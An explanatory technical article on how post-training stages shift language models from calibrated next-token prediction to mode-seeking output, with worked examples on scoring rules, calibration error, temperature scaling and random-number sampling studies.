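# How post-training moves language models from calibrated prediction to mode-seeking generation

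## Prediction, calibration and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and the result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out instructions.

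Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, so a base model tends to spread its predictions about as widely as the text it learned from. Much of post-training rewards good answers instead, and a model can score well by giving one favoured answer nearly every time. This behaviour is called "mode-seeking" because the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. It mostly suits people who want a bug fixed, but is less suitable for those who need to know how uncertain an answer is, want fifty different attempts at a proof, or are using the model to estimate how a population would answer a survey.

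### From scores to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The software generates text by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the network again.

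The user can reshape the distribution before the model samples a token. The usual control is temperature, a number T that divides every score before the softmax. A toy example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At T = 0.5 the leading token's probability rises to 87% and the last token's falls below 0.1%. At T = 2 the leading token's probability is 45%. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

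Sampling draws from the distribution the network computes only when the temperature is 1 and no tokens are cut off. If a network gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, greedy decoding outputs the first answer every time, even though the second answer's 30% can still be read from the network's probabilities. Repetitive output alone therefore doesn't prove that training has narrowed the network's distribution.

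### What pre-training rewards

Suppose people answer a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the training text reflects this. The model assigns probability p to A and the rest to B. The value of p that training favours depends entirely on how the predictions are scored.

Pre-training uses log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If A comes up 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that assigns them those probabilities has a loss of 0.357 nats on A and 1.204 on B, for an average of 0.611. A model that assigns 99/1 has almost no loss on A but 4.605 nats on B, and its average of 1.389 is worse than the 0.693 it would get by assigning 50/50.

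When A occurs 70% of the time, reporting 70/30 gives the lowest expected log loss. If q is the true frequency of A and p is the reported probability, the expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Log loss is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only at the true probability.

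The Brier score is another proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no outcome it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. In the example, a 70/30 forecast has an expected score of 0.21 and a 99/1 forecast has one of 0.294. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first posing, in 1950, the problem of designing a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) keeps Brier's original version, which runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the one used here.

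Language models use log loss and not the Brier score for a practical reason. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, and the Brier score needs the probability of every one of them. Log loss needs only the probability of the text that occurred. It is essentially the only proper rule with that convenience, as Shao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). (They get round the obstacle by applying the Brier score one token at a time, and report gains in translation and summarisation from doing so.)

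Log loss also splits into two parts:

expected log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data‖model)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −q ln q over the possible outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. For the 70/30 question it is 0.611 nats, which is the average log loss of the honest report. No predictor can do better, because people's answers really do vary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q ln(q/p), is the extra loss from predicting p when the true distribution is q. For the 99/1 report it is 0.778 nats. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so minimising log loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from data to model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this identity as the reason pre-training tends to produce calibrated models.

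The order of the two distributions matters. KL(model‖data) averages over the model's outputs instead of the data's, and for the 99/1 report it is only 0.309. If the model reports 100/0 instead, KL(data‖model) becomes infinite, because B occurs in the data but the model gives it zero probability. KL(model‖data) rises only to 0.357, because the model produces only A, which is common in the data. KL(data‖model), often called forward KL, penalizes a model for failing to cover what people do, while reverse KL penalizes it for doing what people don't. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), associate ordinary supervised training with forward KL and the reinforcement learning commonly used in post-training with reverse KL.

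### The same question with credit for a match

Under a different scoring rule for the same question, the model must give one answer and earns a point if it matches the reply of a randomly chosen person. Always answering A earns 0.70 points on average. Sampling at 70/30 earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58.

Psychologists have studied people and other primates in this situation, using two buttons that give rewards at different rates. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* uses the same 70/30 odds to explain the difference between "maximising" and "probability matching". Maximising means always choosing the better button, which gives a reward 70% of the time. Probability matching means choosing the buttons 70% and 30% of the time, which gives a reward 58% of the time.

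More generally, a model that answers A with probability p earns an average of 0.3 + 0.4p, which increases linearly and is highest at p = 1. In expectation, this reward is the linear score, which equals the probability placed on what happened. The linear score is improper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that it encourages forecasters to overstate the modes of what they believe.

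Suppose 70% of people choose one answer and 30% choose another. If a model moves its prediction from 70/30 to 99/1, its expected log loss more than doubles. If the model is instead rewarded when its sampled answer matches that of a random person from the same group, the same move raises its expected reward from 0.58 to 0.696. Much of what post-training does to language models is some version of this move.

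| Model's report (A/B) | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Entropy of the report | Total variation from people | Points per answer when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.00 | 0.580 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.056 | 0.29 | 0.696 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.30 | 0.700 |

Total variation distance (TV), in the fifth column, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions assign to each outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and unlike KL, it doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. The bottom two rows show mode collapse, sometimes called diversity collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable.

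### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with frequencies: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers n(b) in it:

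ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 20 of them its average confidence is 55%, and it gets 10 right. On another 30 its average confidence is 75%, and it gets 21 right. On the remaining 50 its average confidence is 95%, and it gets 40 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Weighted by each group's share of the questions, they give an ECE of 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, of which 0.075 comes from the group with the highest confidence.

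ECE is easy to read, but its value depends on the choice of bins, and a model can get a perfect score even if its confidence gives no indication of which answers are right. The model above gets 71 of 100 right, so if it attached 71% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this point to argue for the Brier score, which does not reward giving every answer the same confidence. They also stress that a model's "confidence" can mean the probabilities it computes over tokens, a percentage it writes in its answer, or hedging and refusals. The token probabilities may be well calibrated while the written percentage is not, or the reverse.

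*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model should be calibrated even on questions it was never graded on. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its log loss by taking some probability away from the favoured answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Pre-training works to lower log loss, so it should make a correction this simple. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. The argument assumes that pre-training finds all such corrections, but this assumption is fairly weak because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.

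To test the idea, they sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as models with 70 billion. But when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up only a small plurality of the samples. According to the paper, this happens because the model cannot predict its final answer before it starts reasoning, so the correction is no longer easy to learn.

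A second qualification is that base models predict the next token and short answers well but generate long documents poorly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of base models' own writing with their log loss on human writing. For a perfect predictor the two would be equal. In practice the entropy per token climbs as the model writes, while the log loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. One odd token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so the text drifts. Larger models help surprisingly little on ordinary prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimate, cutting the calibration error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. This drift is a large part of why people sample at temperatures below 1, and it means that losing some spread has a real benefit.

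### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training, and its most common form is instruction tuning. The model trains on prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models. The loss is still log loss, which is proper, so it still rewards matching the distribution of the training examples. But those examples are now curated answers, which may not vary the way people do. If the example answers to the 70/30 question are all A, the model minimizes log loss by giving A a probability of 100%.

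Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with scoring. People compare pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Training usually also penalises KL divergence from a reference model, the model that this stage started from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers in production seldom run the sequence just once, and they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Rewarding high-scoring answers closely resembles giving credit for a match. Korbak and colleagues show that with no KL penalty the ideal solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. How much spread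 the penalty preserves depends on its weight.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes DPO as a one-stage alternative to RLHF, which first fits a reward model and then optimises against it.

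Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer is right. In a widely used version described in *WildTrace* (2026), the model produces a group of answers to the same question, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. The model can only learn from answers it already produces occasionally. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with a task that gave a reward of 1 for reciting a particular film quotation and 0 otherwise. Qwen2-7B recited it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B did not produce it once in 10,000 samples before training, and training changed nothing. Rewarding near misses can help when the model rarely produces the right answer.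 With this change, a smaller model that started at about 0.5% reached nearly 50%.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), models that do mathematics or act as agents often go straight from instruction tuning to reinforcement learning, without preference tuning. The label "post-trained" therefore covers models trained in different ways, and the same defect may have different causes in different models.

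Some evidence suggests that DPO, rather than SFT, harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was badly calibrated. This fits the theory, since DPO does not use a proper loss, but the comparison covers only one family of small models. SFT may still do harm in other ways. Cao and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of several model families had lower entropy than their base models and higher log loss on human text, similar to the effect of lowering the temperature.

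Little public information exists on the calibration of leading commercial models. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 technical report that the model became less well calibrated after post-training, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for recent releases in nine major model families.

### Calibration, diversity and fidelity

Calibration, diversity and distributional fidelity can each change without the others changing, though people who write about this shift often treat them as one property. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Diversity is how much its outputs vary, and entropy is one way to measure it. Distributional fidelity is how closely the spread of outputs matches some target, such as the answers of a population, and total variation distance (TV) is a natural measure of it.

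In the 70/30 question, a model that always replies "A, and I'm 70% sure" has well-calibrated stated confidence if A is right 70% of the time, yet its answers have no diversity. If a model instead answers A 30% of the time and B 70%, its answers have the same entropy as the human population's, but its total variation distance from that population is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a model that always answers A.

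Better fidelity can even come with worse calibration. Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), using a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, for pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Researchers usually count the majority label as the right answer. Baan and colleagues considered an imaginary classifier that reports the exact distribution of human labels for every pair. Its top choice is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower than that wherever people disagree. Its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it matched the human distribution much less well. When they adjusted RoBERTa's temperature to improve its calibration, its ECE fell to 0.03, but its average TV from the human labels fell only from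 0.26 to 0.22.

The puzzle arises because calibration depends on what counts as correct. If the correct answer to the 70/30 question is whatever the majority says, 70% confidence in the majority answer is 30 points too low and 99% is nearly perfect. But if the correct answer is whatever the next person says, 70% is perfect and 99% is 29 points too high. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without a statement of which outcomes its confidence is compared with.

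Diversity is the easiest of the three to add after post-training, but adding it does not necessarily restore fidelity. Raising the temperature to about 5.4 turns a model's 99/1 split back into 70/30, but it would do the same on a question where 99% of people agree. And if post-training has left the model favouring B, no temperature will bring the probability of A above one half.

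## GPT-4's multiple-choice confidence before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots compare GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after post-training.

Each question has four options labelled A to D. OpenAI took the probability that the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option, grouped these confidences into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The text and caption give no figures for the change, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is usually quoted as 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for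 the post-trained model.

The plots count all four answer options, and the caption suggests that the ECE of 0.074 does too. If so, and if the error is all overconfidence, the post-trained GPT-4 was about 15 points too confident in the answers it chose. For example, suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its top option and is right 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The other three options share 5% of the probability but include the right answer 20% of the time, so their gaps add up to another 15 points. The average gap over the four options is then 7.5 points, half the overconfidence in the top option.

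The base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used. Post-training did change how much probability the model gave its top answer, including when that answer was wrong.

OpenAI did not say which stage of training made calibration worse. It said it used RLHF and described an extra reward for handling unsafe requests correctly, but withheld other details of the training method. It also did not say how it chose the MMLU questions or whether a simple adjustment would have restored calibration.

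Accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the probabilities of answer letters to measure confidence on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time. A model that gets 93% of a group of questions right can't be more than 7 points overconfident on that group. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that post-training preserved calibration.

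### A repair with one number

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar loss of calibration in a model at Anthropic and an easy way to correct it. They first tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and several other question sets. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It also depended on the format. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

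They then ran what they called a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three evaluations.

Dividing every score by the same temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order, so the model still picks the same answers. With two options, the difference between the scores equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the temperature divides it by T. At T = 2.5, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, and 90% becomes 71%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 instead turns 70% into 89%. If one temperature corrects the model's calibration on three evaluations, RLHF must have had roughly the same effect as multiplying all the differences between scores by the same factor.

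Adjusting the temperature also works only if the probabilities still contain information about which answers are right. If the RLHF model had given 99% to every favourite, right or wrong, no temperature could have separated the easy questions from the hard ones. Its more confident answers must still have been right more often, so RLHF distorted the scale of its probabilities but preserved the ranking of answers. Temperature is of little use for a random draw such as a coin flip, because the ranking itself is the error. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature can't undo.

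Later work suggests that post-training makes the ranking worse. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and used the variation among them as a measure of uncertainty. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%, and stretching or compressing the uncertainty scale doesn't change the score. The chat model scored lower than the base model on both sets, with 79.2% against 87.5% on one and 68.1% against 77.8% on the other.

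Cox and colleagues also spread the 12 samples over six rewordings of each question. This barely helped the base model but raised the chat model's scores to 83.6% and 73.1%, closing about half of the gap. The chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording, so 12 answers to one wording measured its uncertainty less accurately. Some of the remaining gap may come from sampling both models at a temperature of 0.6, which hides more of the variation in a model whose distribution is already narrow.

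The best temperature also varied widely across the seven tasks in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which tested several ways to improve the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A fixed temperature of 2.5 was still a strong baseline. Fitting a temperature to five solved examples per task sometimes made calibration worse, because five answers are too few to estimate overall accuracy reliably. Choosing the temperature that brought the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's worked better and improved calibration on every task, but this method requires access to a well-calibrated base model.

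### Repair by further training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested whether further training could improve calibration more than adjusting the temperature. They used four open preference-trained models, three trained with DPO and one, Vicuna, that they list as an RLHF model. The ECE of the models' chosen answers was initially between 14.22% and 20.10%. They then trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers and tested it on 2,000 others from the same sources. This "calibration-aware fine-tuning" cut the ECE to between 2.39% and 6.51% and slightly raised accuracy.

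| Model | ECE after preference training | ECE with fitted temperature | ECE after calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE after the high-accuracy version | Accuracy (original / calibration-aware / high-accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% / 64% / 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% / 45% / 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% / 66% / 85% |
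| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% / 65% / 83% |

The method in the fourth column is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct letter. Its log loss heavily penalises a model for putting 99% on a wrong option, and training on a few thousand questions with known answers was enough to undo much of the overconfidence. Xiao and colleagues also designed an explicit penalty for calibration error, but they report results without it because it made little difference here.

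Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the measure. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over all four options, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning on all four models. It also gave Vicuna a lower ECE for its chosen answers on questions from a source outside the training set. The researchers picked these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so their results don't support their description of the problem as universal.

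They divide models into two regimes to explain when calibration can be repaired. The threshold between them is the accuracy of the most accurate model that current methods can produce with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", because it could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable", because with zero ECE it would have set a higher threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, a model that is right 70% of the time must have some calibration error.

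The second regime therefore holds by definition, and Xiao and colleagues don't measure the threshold directly. High accuracy doesn't in itself prevent good calibration, since a model that is always certain and always right is perfectly calibrated. The researchers' evidence for a trade-off comes from the high-accuracy version of the training, which also teaches the model to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 85% in three of the models, but their ECE stayed at 0.09 or 0.10 even with the explicit penalty. Training with the penalty alone moved the model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

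### The effect of supervised fine-tuning

Preference training is not the only stage that can cause overconfidence. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three base models on example answers, with no preference training. They then tested them on translations of MMLU-style questions in dozens of languages. On the version covering 42 languages, ECE rose in every case:

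- Gemma 2 2B went from 0.051 to 0.185 or 0.317, depending on the training data.
- Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.023 to 0.071 or 0.073.
- Mistral 7B went from 0.041 to 0.053 or 0.066.

Confidence rose even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, the models became more confident but no more accurate. The one exception was on a harder benchmark with up to ten options, where fine-tuning lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13 while its accuracy rose.

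These figures help reconcile the evidence about SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO, not SFT, caused the damage, but their finding came from Mistral 7B, the model that changed least on Huang and colleagues' 42-language test. A result from Mistral alone would make SFT look safer than it is for Gemma.

Huang and colleagues reduced the calibration error with label smoothing, which trains the model to assign slightly less than 100% probability to the next token in the example answer and spread the rest evenly over the alternatives. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, Gemma's ECE on the 42-language test fell from 0.317 to 0.044, and its accuracy barely changed.

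Training with log loss can both cause overconfidence and cure it, and an experiment by He and colleagues helps explain why. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, then tested it on MMLU. In one version, the loss covered only the opening bracket of answers such as "(A)". The model learned the format, and its accuracy and calibration stayed close to those of the base model given solved examples. In another version, the loss covered the letter itself, and the model became overconfident on MMLU. Log loss rewards calibrated probabilities only on the data used to compute it, so confidence that suits an easy task can carry over to a harder one. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, trained on questions like those in their test.

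### Whether letter probabilities are a fair measure

A chat model doesn't usually answer with a bare letter. It might begin with "The answer is" or an explanation, so the probability of "B" as the next token could reflect how the model starts its replies as well as which option it favours. He and colleagues separate the two:

probability of a letter = probability of answering with a letter × probability of that letter, given that the answer is a letter

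If a model answers with a letter 40% of the time and chooses B in 90% of those cases, B has an overall probability of 36%. That figure does not measure the model's confidence in B.

Without solved examples, the base models that He and colleagues tested put little probability on any of the answer letters and looked underconfident. Adding five examples corrected this. The chat models already tended to answer with a letter, and they were overconfident with or without examples. Examples affected the chat models' calibration more when the researchers wrote the prompts as conversations, but the models remained overconfident. Xiao and colleagues corrected for low total probability on the letters by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four, and still found large calibration errors. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence from repeated samples instead of letters, and their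 DPO model was still badly calibrated.

The objection is stronger for models that reason before they answer. If such a model must produce a letter immediately, the letter may differ from the one it would choose after reasoning. If it reasons first, its reasoning usually reaches an answer before it writes the letter, so the letter's probability is close to 100%. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model samples, and measuring it takes many attempts. Most users also never see token probabilities, only the confidence that the model states in words or numbers.

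### From letters to running text

For running text, the equivalent test of calibration is whether the entropy of a model's own writing matches its log loss on human writing. Base models' entropy is too high, so the drop that Cao and colleagues found after instruction tuning at first improves calibration. But in the largest models, entropy falls too far, ending up below log loss.

In the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and both effects were larger in larger models. Cao and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't hold across model families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase calibration error, though they suspect the software was converting text into tokens incorrectly.

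Both too little and too much entropy make text worse. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model, low-entropy passages were repetitive or copied from the training data, and high-entropy passages were incoherent. Raising the temperature can't simply restore what instruction tuning removed, because it makes every unlikely token more probable, including those that make the text incoherent.

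In theory, one could apply the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Earlier work that Cao and colleagues cite proved that this can correct a model's entropy without raising its log loss, but it requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues proved that a faster approximation exists. It adjusts each token's probability according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have, so a token that tends to lead to incoherence becomes less likely. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict this future entropy accurately. If so, text can be coherent without losing variety. But the procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary.

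## Coin flips and random numbers

A request for a random number has no right answer, so a model that strongly favours one number is making an error, whereas a model that strongly favours one option on an exam question may be correct. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published on the forum LessWrong in November 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus, included random numbers among its examples and popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models.

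janus compared two OpenAI models, the GPT-3 base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. To the question "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, and it often gave the tokens of this reply probabilities above 99%. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Describing the number as the roll of a fair die didn't help, because text-davinci-002 then favoured the highest number.

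janus found evidence that training did not simply have the effect of lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. The two models' rankings of the numbers also looked unrelated, and temperature can't change a ranking. When janus rewrote part of the reply about bugs and let the model continue, the model often returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. The collapse did depend on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002's random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

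The post's original title attributed the behavior to RLHF. On 19 November janus announced a correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Janus's observations were still valid, even though RLHF could not explain them.

A reply in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other two models'. The reply suggested that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, keeps a model close to its starting point. The evidence was limited because two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a shell command, and janus had already found little collapse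 with a prompt of that kind.

OpenAI then published GPT-4's calibration plots, and the reply's author added a note accepting them as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. The author still knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does. One reader objected that next-token entropy can miss the problem. An OpenAI model trained too hard to produce positive text ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model might have fairly high entropy at each token and still end every story the same way.

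### Two hundred calls to GPT-4o

Neither post could isolate a cause, because OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained these models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) combined tests of GPT-4o with experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

In the first test, GPT-4o received each request for a random value in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. For an integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. For an integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97%. Coin flips came up heads 85% of the time, and 47% of the letters it gave were G. When the prompt ruled out 42, it never gave that number but answered 37 in 52% of calls.

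They also spelled out the distribution they wanted:

| Requested distribution | GPT-4o's most common answer | TV from the request |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A in 100% of calls | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | the first in 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in 100% | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | the first in 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 equally often | one number in 94% | 0.74 |

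The instructions affected the model's answers. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages to 30% A and 70% B, all 200 answers changed from A to B. In the third request, GPT-4o never gave the forbidden numbers, but it also never gave 5. It responded to each distribution as if the request were for a single best answer.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Jang and colleagues also examined the scores behind these answers. When the prompt requested a 70/30 split, A's score was 14.75 nats above B's, which gives B a probability of about one in 2.5 million. Without the request, the gap was 6.5 nats, so asking for B 30% of the time made B less likely.

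A temperature of T divides the gap by T. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847 nats. Shrinking a gap of 14 nats to that size requires a temperature of 14/0.847, or about 16.5, and the measured gap of 14.75 nats requires 17.4. By comparison, a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's interface allows temperatures up to 2, and at that setting B would come up about once in 1,600 calls.

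A temperature of 17 would also raise the probability of every other token in the vocabulary, so most replies would be neither A nor B. If the request is for equal shares, no temperature is high enough, since any gap in the scores makes one option more likely. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures as high as 10 in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The draws still failed statistical tests, and the models often failed to produce an answer in the required format.

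### Evidence that post-training is responsible

GPT-4o's base version is not public, so Jang and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families. They gave each base model and its instruction-tuned version five target distributions and made 200 calls for each. They counted a total variation distance above 0.20 as a failure.

| Model | Mean TV, base | Mean TV, instruction-tuned | Targets failed, base | Targets failed, instruction-tuned |
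|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three base models failed both targets that spread unequal shares over the numbers 1 to 5. Post-training lowered Llama's TV on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02, but average TV rose in all three families. It also rose in all three when the test was repeated with a different random seed.

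Mistral is the most informative of the three about RLHF because, according to public descriptions, its developers used supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Its mean TV still more than doubled, which supports the 2023 reply's point that fine-tuning alone can cause collapse. In the multiple-choice tests by Nakkiran and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to the calibration of other Mistral models. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions therefore may not carry over to random draws.

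The developers of OLMo 2 released a checkpoint from every stage of its training, so Jang and colleagues could measure how much the error grew at each stage. Mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09, and RLVR added about 0.03. Each stage started from the previous stage's model, so these increases don't measure what DPO or RLVR would do alone.

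The amount of training can't explain the collapse. The control was Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen and was then trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 0.540.

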